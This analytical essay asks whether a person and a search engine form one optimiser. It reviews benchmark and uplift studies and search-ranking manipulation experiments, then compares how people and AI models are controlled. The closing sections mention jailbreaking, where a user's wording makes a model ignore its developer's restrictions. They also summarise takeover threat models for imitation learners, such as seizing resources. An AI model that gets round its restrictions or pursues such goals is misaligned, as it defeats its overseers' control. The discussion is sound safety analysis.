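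Much of this dispute matters less to the question of optimisation than it seems to. Even if Adams and Aizawa are completely right about minds, the person and the search engine could still be one optimisation process. Lifting a cup takes both nerves and muscles, though nerves are not part of a muscle. Natural selection optimises without a mind, and Flint's definition counts even the bricks of a house as part of the system that builds it.

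The objection is still right that we need a reason to draw the system's boundary in one place rather than another. If the search engine is part of the system, the power station that keeps it running might seem to be part of it too. One reasonable boundary includes only things whose contribution changes with the person's target. A search engine returns different pages for "brass fittings" and "octopuses", but the power station supplies the same electricity for both.

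### Crews and shared tools

In the 1990s, the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed distributed cognition, an approach that starts from groups rather than one person's mind and studies people and their instruments together as they do a particular kind of work. One of his cases was navigation on the USS *Palau*, an American naval vessel. Some of the crew took bearings on landmarks, and others plotted the bearings on a map to find the ship's position. A researcher can follow the information from landmark to bearing to map without deciding whose mind contains it, and the question of which sailor "really" found the position becomes much less interesting.

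In the repairer's case, the working group might consist of her, her phone, a colleague she rings for advice and the customer who described the fault. Google's engineers, who take no part in the repair, belong to another working group, whose job is running a search engine. Both groups use the same software.

The LessWrong user who proposed the term "outcome influencing system" has a simpler example of such an overlap. Two carpenters share one saw, and neither can cut wood without it, so the saw is part of both systems. If the carpenters are brothers with a family business, the business is another system that contains both of them and the saw. This suggests that nobody has to pick a single correct boundary for a person with a search engine. But anyone who calls "the system" powerful or dangerous has to say which system they mean.

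Everyone on board the *Palau* presumably wanted the ship to arrive safely, whereas a search company and its users share only some of their aims.

### Google as an optimiser in its own right

In the LessWrong exchange about hammers, one side also claimed that Google has no goals of its own, and that its power is only the power of the people who built it, the people who maintain it and the site owners whose links it relies on. The other side objected that the same could be said of any artificial general intelligence, however powerful. Nobody can hold the links between millions of websites in their head, so Google's engineers cannot themselves solve the problem that Google solves. They can only work out how to build something that will. Even a person with enough time and notepaper to follow Google's procedure by hand would just be carrying out Google's computation.

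The objection seems right about power. Stockfish plays far better chess than the people who wrote it, so it would be strange to credit its wins only to their skill at chess. But this does not show that Google's search software has goals. The company decides which version of the software to run, so any goal beyond ranking pages for a query probably belongs to the company.

The commenters disagreed about whether companies have goals too. One pointed out that Google claims to want to organise the world's information and acts roughly as if it does. A sceptic answered that adding profit and executive pay would make that description more accurate, and that a company can fall apart if its people find a better place to pursue their own goals. To predict what a company will do, the sceptic would look at its board and managers rather than its past behaviour. The first side replied that animals are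 uneasy coalitions too, since they are full of bacteria with their own reproductive goals, and that assuming an animal has goals still predicts its behaviour reasonably well.

We can test for a goal, as Yudkowsky does, by asking whether assuming one makes behaviour shorter to describe. The repairer's goal is enough to explain why a page of results lists suppliers of brass fittings, but not why there are advertisements above them. To predict those, we have to assume that the company has a goal too, even if no single person there has exactly that goal.

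So there is good reason to speak of two optimisers. They are also coupled, in a sense Piredda takes from dynamical systems theory, because the variables of one change with those of the other. The ranking affects what the repairer clicks on, and her clicks very slightly affect later rankings. She works on her problem for an afternoon, whereas the company adjusts its ranking over years and for all its users at once.

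For most searches, the distinction makes little difference, because users who never found anything would leave and the company would lose them. It matters when the company would gain from showing the repairer something she would not have chosen with full information. Treating her and the search engine as one system with one goal then hides a conflict of interest.

### Who does the selecting

The bits formula gives one way to divide the credit between the search engine and the repairer. Suppose a million pages match her query. The search engine puts ten of them on the first page of results, and she picks one.

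- Ranking: log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 10) ≈ 16.6 bits
- Her choice: log₂(10 ÷ 1) ≈ 3.3 bits

By this count, the search engine does about five-sixths of the selecting, and all of it if she clicks the top result without reading the others.

These figures measure how much each step narrows the field. They measure optimisation for her goal only if the ten pages are the best ten for her purposes and she picks the best of those. A search engine that showed ten matching pages at random would also cut a million pages to ten. On average, the best of those ten would rank about one-eleventh of the way down the million, so finding it would amount to roughly 3.5 bits of optimisation, which would come from her choice.

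The split also depends on where we start counting. If the web has 50 billion pages, the query reduces them to a million, which is another 15.6 bits. The repairer chose the words and the search engine did the matching, and the formula doesn't determine which of them to credit for those bits. Her share of the 35.5 bits is 18.9, or slightly over half, if we credit her, and less than a tenth if we credit the search engine.

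The person supplies both the query and the goal behind it, even on the count that favours the search engine. If the repairer had been tired of boilers and typed "jobs in a garden centre", the search engine would have done the same amount of ranking to help her leave the trade.

Another philosopher, Keith Butler, used control to argue against extended minds. He said that external things such as notebooks may help, but control always lies inside the head, and this could be what distinguishes a truly cognitive system. Clark replies that the same test would shrink the mind even within the brain. If final control lies in the frontal lobes, the test would exclude everything else, including a lifetime of stored knowledge.

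Clark's reply is persuasive about where the mind ends. But changing what the pair does is a different problem, and for that it is very useful to know which of them makes the final decision. Persuading the repairer to buy from a local firm would change the outcome at once.

Her control is limited because she cannot choose a supplier she never sees. The search company decides what appears on the first page, and only experiments can show how much this changes what people believe or want.

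### What the choice of boundary changes

The philosopher Vincent Müller thinks the argument over extended minds is merely verbal, because it is about how far the word "mental" applies. He is right about much of what matters for safety. If somebody uses a search engine to learn how to make a poison, the poison is just as deadly whichever system we credit with the optimising. The police can still arrest the poisoner, and the search company can still remove the page from its results.

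Where people draw the system's boundary affects what they think to test. Testers who assess the poisoner and the search engine separately might find only a person who knows no chemistry and a program that returns links, and they would not see what the two can do together. Testers who start with the pair are much less likely to miss this.

Which system is doing the optimising also affects whose aims people examine. If the repairer is the only optimiser, it is enough to know that she means well. If the search company is optimising too, her good intentions do not guarantee a good result, because the company may have tuned the ranking for something she doesn't care about. Someone who wants better outcomes might then do more by changing how the company makes money than by teaching its users to search more carefully.

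Finally, where we draw the boundary could change how seriously we take interference. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with somebody's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. Stealing Otto's notebook would then be closer to injuring him than to ordinary theft. If a search engine were part of the repairer's mind in the same way, secretly altering her results would be like tampering with her memory. If it is only her tool, doing so is more like selling her a faulty pressure gauge. The gauge is probably the better comparison for someone who checks what she reads, but less convincing for someone who believes whatever comes up first.

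## What a search engine adds to a person, and what an AI model adds to that

To replace the invented scores for the boiler repairer with real ones, researchers would ideally give the same tasks to people with no tools, people with a search engine, and people with both a search engine and an AI model. The difference in scores between the first two groups would be the uplift from searching, and the difference between the last two would be the further uplift from AI.

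Few experiments come close to this. Many compare an AI model working alone with people who have a search engine. That doesn't measure uplift, but it gives a rough idea of what people could gain by handing the whole task to the model, as Max H's bad chess player does with Stockfish.

### Questions that are hard to look up

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions and tried to make them impossible to answer just by searching. Rein and colleagues, who published the set in 2024, tested this by giving the questions to highly skilled people from outside the subject and letting them use the web freely. These non-experts spent over 30 minutes on each question, on average, and got 34% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). People with a PhD in the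 relevant subject, or studying for one, got 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards.

Every question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Suppose that a person either knows an answer or guesses at random. If k is the share of answers that the person knows, then

score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

A score of 34% gives k = 12%, and a score of 65% gives k = 53%. This is a crude estimate, because people can often rule out an option or two without knowing the answer. But it suggests that the non-experts found only about one answer in eight in half an hour with the whole web. They may have already known some of those, but we can't tell how many because the published results include no group that worked without the web.

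This is probably because the questions take several steps of reasoning. A search engine can find a page about each step, but someone from another field may not know what the steps are, or may not realise that two pages use the same word for different things. These people lacked skill, and a search engine mostly adds knowledge.

AI models have improved a lot on the same material. On a subset called GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 scored 39% around the time the test came out. By June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 94.1% and GPT-5.5 93.5%, according to LabIndex, a site that collects benchmark results. LabIndex also cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions may be invalid, so there is little room for further improvement.

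The models' 94% and the non-experts' 34% come from different sets of questions, so they can't be compared directly. Diamond consists of 198 questions that the expert checkers answered correctly and that, as Vals AI points out, no more than one non-expert in three got right. The non-experts' score on Diamond therefore cannot be above a third, however much the search engine helped them with the questions that Rein and colleagues left out. Choosing questions that the expert checkers had answered correctly probably raised the experts' score on Diamond, which LabIndex gives as 81.3%. The selection doesn't explain the models' rise from 39% to 94%, because the questions stayed the same.

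A non-expert with one of the newer models could copy its answers. On questions like these, that would help far more than a search engine does, if the person was willing to accept answers they could not check.

### Facts that are hard to find

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests something closer to what search engines are for. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are easy to check but hard to find. One asks for the name of a learning institution, and the clues include a three-day event it held in 2002. For each question, the writers made sure that another person could not answer it within ten minutes. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), they also confirmed that the AI models of the time failed, including an early version of OpenAI's own research agent.

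Several teams have since measured how well people do on questions of this kind:

- *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a test in which people tried BrowseComp questions with nothing but web search, and could not give up on a question until they had spent at least two hours on it. The same people tried new questions whose answers depend on facts published within the previous 90 days.
- Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *K-BrowseComp*, wrote a Korean version. They gave 60 of the questions to four native speakers, who had 30 minutes for each and could use search engines but not language models.
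- *MERRIN* (2026) tests whether people and AI agents can find and combine evidence from a messy web, where some of it is not text. Five undergraduates answered 50 of its questions using ordinary web search.

| Test | People with web search | Best AI result in the same study |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, in *LiveBrowseComp* | 30% | 77.3% (Seed 2.0) |
| Questions about the last 90 days, in *LiveBrowseComp* | 31% | 43.2% (GPT-5.4) |
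| Korean questions, in Lee and colleagues | 15% | 43.3% (GPT-5.5) |
| Mixed evidence, in *MERRIN* | 71.4% | 40.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

A person with no search engine would presumably score almost nothing on BrowseComp, since the facts are obscure and there are no options to guess from. So nearly all of the 30% comes from searching. By Yudkowsky's measure this is a lot of optimisation, because the right answer is one of a huge number of possible names, dates and titles. Searching is also slow, and people still failed on most of the questions after two hours or more.

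The Korean result shows that much of the difference between people and models comes from speed. People ran out of time in 44 of the 60 attempts, which took 22 hours in total. They gave 16 answers, of which 9 were right, while GPT-5.5 gave 50, of which 26 were right. Answers from either were right about half the time, and the model did better because it reached an answer much more often. Somebody who needs to act on the answer might still prefer the person, who admits when they haven't found one.

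The comparison also depends on who wrote the questions. Korean speakers wrote 30 of the 60, and the other 30 came from an AI agent that Lee and colleagues had instructed to write questions other models would fail. People solved 8 of the agent's questions but only 1 of the Korean speakers' questions. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the agent's and 15 of the Korean speakers'.

The models' high scores on BrowseComp come partly from memory. With its search tools switched off, MiniMax M2.5 could still answer 44.5% of the questions at least once in four attempts. *LiveBrowseComp* then gave the models a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer, and MiniMax M2.5's score fell to 8.0%. The search results evidently drew it away from answers it could already give. *LiveBrowseComp* also found that more than half of the models' queries were based on information that first appeared in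 the model's own reasoning, so the models were often using the web to check a guess.

This advantage disappears on the questions about the last 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without searching and between 28.0% and 43.2% with it, while people did as well as they had on the older questions. The best model's lead over people shrank from 47 percentage points to 12. Even that comparison may be unfair to people, because the question writers discarded any question that one of three testers solved within 30 minutes. It may also be unfair to the models, which lacked the methods that commercial agents often use to summarise what they have read.

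Newer models score even higher on the original BrowseComp test. GPT-6 Astra scores 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 90.4%, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Vellum. Better searching surely explains some of the improvement, but the more a model remembers, the less its score on a fixed set of questions measures how well it would find something new.

*MERRIN* is evidence that models have not overtaken people at searching in general. The undergraduates answered 59.2% of the questions correctly within five minutes, and 71.4% when they could take longer. The AI agents gained very little from extra time. The study is small, and the gap may already have narrowed because Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer among the strongest models. But the results suggest that a person can still contribute to the search, for example by noticing which sources are good.

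### When searching leaves people worse off

A person who fails to find the answer on tests like these loses only time, but searching can also leave people believing something false that they would otherwise have doubted. In *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked 3,006 people to rate the accuracy of recent news stories and encouraged some of them to search online first. Those people were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true than people who did not search, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. The researchers repeated the experiment four times and got consistent results.

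The 19% is a relative increase. If 30 people in 100 believed a false story without searching, about 36 would believe it after searching. The effect is modest, but it is the opposite of what most people would expect, and "look it up" is very common advice.

The effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned lower-quality pages. A plausible explanation is that a false story has distinctive names and phrases, and searching for them mostly turns up other pages that repeat the story. Better pages may not exist yet if the story is only a day or two old. Aslett and colleagues also found that searching increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources, though the evidence for true stories from mainstream sources was inconsistent.

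If we rank outcomes by the accuracy of people's beliefs, the search engine's contribution was negative for false stories. In the fittings supplier example, it was negative only under a ranking that the repairer wasn't using, but here people were presumably trying to find out the truth and ended up further from it. As with the boiler that runs but leaks carbon monoxide, nothing prompted them to search again. The result probably doesn't apply to most boiler repairs, because many good pages about them have existed for years.

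Searching can also lead people to overestimate their own knowledge. Across nine experiments, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found in *Searching for Explanations* that people who looked up explanations online mistook access to information for their own understanding. The searchers even rated their knowledge more highly on topics unrelated to their searches, as Pacific Standard's *Searching the Internet Creates an Illusion of Knowledge* reports.

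The act of searching seems to raise people's confidence in their ability to explain things, apart from whatever they learn by it. In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) had some people search for explanations and gave others the same explanations to read. The people who had searched rated their ability to explain things higher.

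Clark might answer that these people were not mistaken. If a search engine can be part of somebody's mind, they do in some sense know whatever they can find in seconds. Fisher's example of a flight without Wi-Fi shows the problem with this, since the passenger still feels confident but can no longer look anything up. Overconfidence can do harm even with an internet connection, because somebody who believes they understand gas boilers after an hour of reading may not ring an engineer when they should.

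These studies also show why asking people how much a search engine helps them isn't enough. People who confuse what they know with what they can look up are poor judges of that help, so researchers have to compare groups that differ only in their tools.

### Adding a language model to the search engine

The closest thing to a clean test of what AI adds to search is a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no experience of laboratory biology to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, including search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube, but language models and the AI summaries in search results were blocked. The other 77 could use the same websites, plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked alone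 on a series of laboratory tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no teaching beyond safety and a general introduction to language models. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

The main outcome was whether a person completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person is consistent with chance.

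This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the sequence. Hong and colleagues had assumed even higher rates when they chose the size of the trial. They estimate that, at the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

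They therefore pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. This analysis suggests that having a language model makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 30% of people complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that about 43% would complete it with a language model as well, but the interval runs from 22% to 79%. Under the statistical model, the probability of any benefit is about 86%.

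Other results suggest a modest benefit. Growing cells was the task people most often completed, and 68.8% of the model group succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group completed the step. Language models seem to have helped people get started and get further, without helping many more to finish.

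Both groups of participants rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Over the eight weeks, people without a language model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while people who had one became less convinced that it was helping. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

These results are surprising because the models were already outscoring experts on written tests in some areas of biology. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Some skills may also be easier to learn from a video than from text. Max H's conclusion that a person with a computer does at least as well as the program alone is not reassuring here. A language model in a browser cannot do laboratory work alone, so the person's manual skill and judgement limit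 what the two can achieve together.

The models date from mid-2025. They included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 when the trial began, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because models and people's skill in using them will both improve. The result is best read as a baseline for that summer, since the uplift from a 2026 model could be larger.

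### Forecasting with help, and without people

Forecasting is a good test of what AI adds because nobody can look up the answers, and forecasts can later be checked against events. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) describes an early trial in which 991 people could consult a language model while answering six forecasting questions. The researchers set up one assistant to give good advice in the style of "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events usually happen). A control group got an older, weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

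People with either of the stronger assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. The control group also had a model, so this measures the gain from a better assistant. The gain over a search engine alone could be larger or smaller.

The strangest finding is that even the assistant designed to give poor advice beat the control. Without one of the six questions, which had an outsized effect on the results, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. Perhaps it helps people to have any definite number to argue with, or perhaps the underlying model was useful despite its instructions. Six questions are too few to tell. Dropping one question moved the good assistant's figure from under 30% to over 40%, which is a reason not to take either assistant's number very literally.

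AI systems have become good forecasters on their own. In early 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus ran a tournament comparing AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 100 questions, and the professionals were clearly better (Wilson and Bash). A year later, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions about events in the first months of 2026. The professionals still won, but very narrowly, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

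Later in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing comparison of people and models. Some of its questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on those by May. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and are probably a better test of human-like judgement. On these, a system from a company called Cassi became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

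The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with roughly 50 or 60 questions, ranks people and bots on the same leaderboard. *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a system made by a company called Mantic finished eighth out of 549 in 2025, the first AI to reach the top ten. In 2026, an AI system reportedly won one of the Cups. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that AI systems should, in theory, match the best human forecasters in about six months, and added that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots.

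A single Cup is a noisy measurement, because with only 60 questions a few lucky calls can move somebody a long way. The rankings also depend on whom one counts. One of Metaculus' own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%, but many entrants answered only a handful of questions. Among the 54 who had answered most of the questions, the bot was still 33rd, slightly below the middle, according to figures in *AI forecasting in 2026*. The human entrants presumably search the web, and some probably consult AI models too, so the leaderboard does not compare unaided people with machines.

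In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same language model, DeepSeek-R1, with different ways of searching for information. Their scores were so close that the differences could easily be noise. The comparison does not show how the bots would have done with no search at all. But once a forecaster can find recent news, switching to a different search engine seems to matter much less than switching to a better model.

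If an AI system forecasts about as well as a superforecaster, an ordinary person can get most of the benefit by copying its numbers. Improving on them is harder, and depends partly on whether the person and the model make different mistakes. The person still chooses which questions to ask. For a boiler repairer wondering whether the price of brass will rise, a good forecast would help more than any search result, because no web page contains the answer.

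### Whether the gains compound

All of these experiments measure a gain on one task. The gain could matter much more if it also helped people build better tools, which would help them build better tools still. Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer best known for the computer mouse, hoped for something of this sort. He wanted to augment human intellect, which he defined as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", understand it and find solutions. In the passage, which Nielsen (2015) quotes, Engelbart rejects "isolated clever tricks" in favour of a whole way of working that combines people's hunches with powerful concepts and electronic aids. A good search engine fits this description rather well.

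Engelbart became a test case in 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were debating whether an AI could improve itself explosively. Their posts later became part of a book they wrote with colleagues. Hanson had imagined "UberTool", a company whose tools are so good at improving one another that it outgrows its competitors, and asked whether Engelbart's project was a real attempt to create one. Engelbart's inventions spread worldwide, but his own group never got far ahead of everyone else.

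Yudkowsky's explanation was that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Engelbart*, the mouse made people more productive but not much better at finding further ways to become more productive.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that a new tool raises output by 10%, and that each gain helps toolmakers to achieve another gain k times as large. The total gain is

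10% × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …)

If k is 0.5, the gains add up to 20% and then more or less stop. If k is 0.9, they add up to 100%. If k is 1 or more, the total keeps growing as long as k stays that high. The size of the first gain is almost no help in predicting which of these will happen. Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue, and k is a very simplified measure of those returns.

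Several readers thought Yudkowsky was underestimating computers. One commenter on *Recursion, Magic*, another of his posts from the debate, could not believe that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, especially at making better computer tools. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued that Engelbart's dream had come true and that the UberTool was the internet, Google and the rest of the world's computing. The commenter added that no engineer could lay out a chip with two billion transistors without using the previous generation of chips.

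The commenters have a good point about computing as a whole, where each generation of machines has helped to design the next. They are less convincing about any one tool. An engineer at Google can look up an error message and so finish the next version of the search engine slightly sooner, but hardly any searches are like that. When the repairer finds her fittings, she can fix the boiler, but the search engine gets only one more click to learn from.

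Speed matters as well as k. Each round of improvement in computing has had to wait for people to think of a better design, test it and build it, which can take years. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias accepted that the computer industry had been improving itself for decades, but expected the dramatic change to come when people were no longer part of the process and it could run at full speed.

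An AI model is more likely than a search engine to bring that about, because it can write and test some of the code for its successor. This could both raise k and shorten each round. Scores on GPQA or in a forecasting tournament don't measure the size of these effects. Researchers would need to measure how much faster AI developers improve their models with help from current ones, using a proper comparison group, as Hong and colleagues did for their novices.

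## Who can steer a person with a search engine

A search engine can make a person more powerful without making them harder to steer. The user steers the search engine, the company that runs it can steer the user by changing how it ranks results, and outsiders such as employers and courts can steer both the user and the company.

### The user's control over the search engine

The boiler repairer has almost complete control over her search. She sets its direction by typing "brass fittings", corrects it by adding "wholesale", and ends it by closing the page. The search engine has no plan that her leaving would disrupt, although the company might earn a little more if she stayed.

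The repairer has much less control over what happened before she typed. Many site owners work hard to get their pages near the top of the results, which is called search engine optimisation. *The SEO effect* distinguishes "white hat" methods, which follow the search engine's guidelines, from "black hat" methods, which break them. Search engines remove sites that use black hat methods from the results until the owners fix them. The repairer benefits from this policing but has no say in it. The search company can direct site owners by publishing rules, correct them by demanding changes and stop them by removing their pages.

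She could switch to a different search engine if she disliked the results. Few people do. About 92% of searches outside mainland China take place on a single search engine, according to Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*

### How far a biased ranking can move people

The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson tested whether a search company could change how its users vote. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), they reported five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Some participants, who knew little about an Australian election, read about its candidates on a mock search engine. According to Communications of the ACM, some saw a ranking with one candidate's best pages near the top, others saw the opponent's best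 pages there, and the rest saw a balanced mixture. Epstein and Robertson found that biased rankings could shift voting preferences towards the favoured candidate by 20% or more, and by much more in some groups.

The fifth experiment took place in India during the 2014 general election, with 2,150 people. The effect was only about 12%, according to the news site Oneindia. Indian voters had presumably heard about their own candidates for months, which would make them harder to sway than people reading about foreign politicians for the first time.

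Writing for ProMarket, Epstein called this one of the largest behavioural effects ever identified. The percentages make it sound larger than it is, because they are relative increases. If x people choose the favoured side before searching and x′ choose it afterwards, then

manipulation power = (x′ − x) ÷ x

In one of Epstein and Li's experiments, 246 people saw a biased ranking. The number who chose the side their ranking favoured rose from 124 before searching to 155 afterwards. That is a 25% increase in the number of people, but the favoured side's share rose by about 13 percentage points, from 50% to 63%.

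Even a small effect could decide a close election. Suppose that 80% of voters search online, that a tenth of those are undecided, and that the undecided voters start out evenly split between two candidates. A manipulation power of 12% would move 6% of these undecided voters from one candidate to the other. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would shift by 12% of the undecided voters, or about 1% of the electorate, which is more than the winning margin in some elections. This assumes that every undecided voter who searches sees the biased ranking and that nothing else changes their mind before they vote.

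The result has held up in later experiments. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) repeated the test with 3,600 people, most of them American, using the 2015 British election. Everyone could read the same 30 real web pages for up to 15 minutes, and only the order differed. Votes for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0%, compared with 37.1% in the earlier experiment. Epstein and Li then tested topics other than elections on people who said they had no strong opinions about them. The increases were 25.0% for whether AI is useful or dangerous, 30.9% for fracking, and 17.8% for whether people are born gay.

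Warnings reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. It fell to 22.1% when Epstein and colleagues put a banner above the results warning that the ranking favoured one candidate, and to 13.8% when they labelled each result with the candidate it favoured. Only a ranking that alternated between the candidates prevented the effect.

Without a warning, noticing the bias did not protect people. About 8% of participants wrote a comment that showed they had noticed it. Votes for the favoured candidate rose by 67.9% among them, compared with 36.8% among everyone else. The people who noticed may have read more of the results and so seen more biased material. Some of the others probably noticed the bias too but did not mention it.

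One explanation for the effect is that thousands of simple searches teach people to trust the top result. Somebody who looks up the capital of Kentucky finds the right answer at the top. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* argues that when the same person later searches for the best brand of guitar, they still trust the top result, even though that question has no single right answer. The repairer might do the same when she searches for the best brand of boiler.

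There are good reasons to be cautious about these findings. *The Multiple Platforms Effect* describes itself as the 13th study in a series, and the replications described here all come from Epstein and his collaborators. The Benton Institute's *Research in India suggests Google search results can influence an election* calls him a vocal critic of Google. That does not make the results wrong, but a close replication by a team without him would be stronger evidence than another study from his group. Epstein and colleagues measured opinions straight after the search, so the results don't show how long the changes last. The experiments show what a biased ranking could do, but they are not evidence that any search company has tried to swing an election.

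Another limitation of the British election experiment is that participants could not change the query. Real users can, and that is how they correct a search that has gone in the wrong direction. A real user who saw only praise for David Cameron could search for "criticism of David Cameron". Many people wouldn't bother, though, so the effect outside the experiment might be only a little smaller.

If the findings are roughly right, a search company can steer undecided people in a direction it chose beforehand, and can correct that direction by changing the ranking for everybody at once. But it cannot count on moving any particular person. In Epstein and Li's experiment on AI, the favoured side gained only 31 people out of 246. Over millions of users, the company could predict the average change quite well, so it can steer a population much more reliably than it can steer the repairer. It is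 also poor at stopping people, since the repairer would ring a colleague if it removed every page about brass fittings.

### What restrains the pair

Several things limit what the repairer can do with the answers she finds, though outsiders rarely choose what she searches for. Her employer can tell her which boilers to repair and withhold her pay if she repairs others. The law rules out some ways of making money, such as selling customers parts they don't need and lying about it. If she does a bad job, customers can complain or warn other people. Shared values also restrain her, and they probably require the least effort from others, because nobody needs to watch a person who doesn't want to cheat.

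People act slowly enough for the other restraints to work. Even with a search engine, somebody planning a fraud has to read the pages, write the letters and sleep. If this takes three weeks, a bank or a suspicious relative has that long to notice, and can then usually stop the person by closing an account or calling the police.

A person's rivals can use search engines too. If a landlord searches for excuses to keep a deposit, the tenant can look up the rules on deposits. A new scam may work well until victims describe it online, after which anyone who receives the same message can look it up. Access to a search engine protects people less well when attacking is easier than defending. For example, someone who has swallowed poison may not have time to search for the antidote.

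Search engines have also weakened an old restraint, the need to go through other people to get information. A person who wanted to know about poisons once had to ask a librarian or a pharmacist, or at least borrow a book, and somebody might have wondered why. Today that person can find much of the same information without speaking to anyone. The search company may keep a record of the query, which can help the police afterwards, but the person is less likely to face questions at the time.

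### Controlling people and controlling AI systems

Developers can do things to an AI model that no employer could do to an employee. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | With a person | With an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Parents, schools and employers influence part of what the person learns | Developers choose the training data and what to reward |
| Testing | The person remembers earlier tests and may guess the purpose of the next one | Developers can reset the model and run thousands of variations |
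| Inspecting | Others have to rely mostly on words and behaviour | Developers can record all the internal calculations, but understand only some of them |
| Copying | Impossible | Developers can give every copy the same correction, but every copy may also share the same fault |
| Incentives | Pay, reputation and fear of prison | None of these applies directly |
| Stopping | Dismissal or arrest | Switching off every copy, if the developers control them all |

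An employer who could wipe a job applicant's memory and repeat the interview 10,000 times would learn a great deal about how that applicant behaves under pressure. The employer could offer a bribe in one interview and pretend to leave the safe open in the next. Developers can run tests like these on a model, and it has no legal right to refuse. They can also afford to spend far more on correcting a model than anyone would spend on one employee, because the correction applies to every copy.

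These advantages belong to whoever has the model. Users sometimes get round a developer's restrictions by finding wording that makes the model ignore them, a practice called jailbreaking. The model is arguably still easy to steer, but the user is now steering it, so this does little to help the developer and doesn't protect anyone the user wants to harm. If somebody steals a copy, the developer can't reset that copy or switch it off.

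People are fairly easy to restrain, even for those who have no special access to them. A shopkeeper who knows nothing about a customer's upbringing can still expect the customer to want a good reputation and to fear arrest. Societies have been learning to use such motives for thousands of years. So a developer may well be able to steer a model before release better than any employer can steer a person, but the rest of society could find the person easier to deal with.

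### The argument from precedent

People have had search engines for more than 25 years and none of them has taken over the world, so perhaps a machine that behaves like a person would be safe too. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a similar argument about imitation learners, AI systems that predict what a person would do in a given situation and then do it. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitation learner that took control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human. Training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from a human, so Cohen and Hutter think that anyone who predicts a catastrophe needs a very careful argument.

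Cohen and Hutter reply to six such arguments, most of which involve some part of the imitator pursuing a goal of its own. Yudkowsky, for example, argued that a very good predictor has to decide what to think about. Whatever makes those decisions has the goal of predicting accurately, and it might achieve that goal best by seizing the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part has only seen its choices affect the calculation it belongs to, which ends when the prediction comes out. The simplest explanation of its experience is that its choices affect nothing else. Believing otherwise would require a more complicated picture of the world, with no evidence for the extra part, so it would have no reason to look for a way out of the computer.

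Another argument, from the AI researcher David Krueger, is that "achieve this as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "achieve this as a human would". An imitator might learn the simpler rule and then go to extremes that no human would consider. Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human plans from perfect ones. Even people who spend hours on the wording of a paper do not first take over the world to prevent interruptions.

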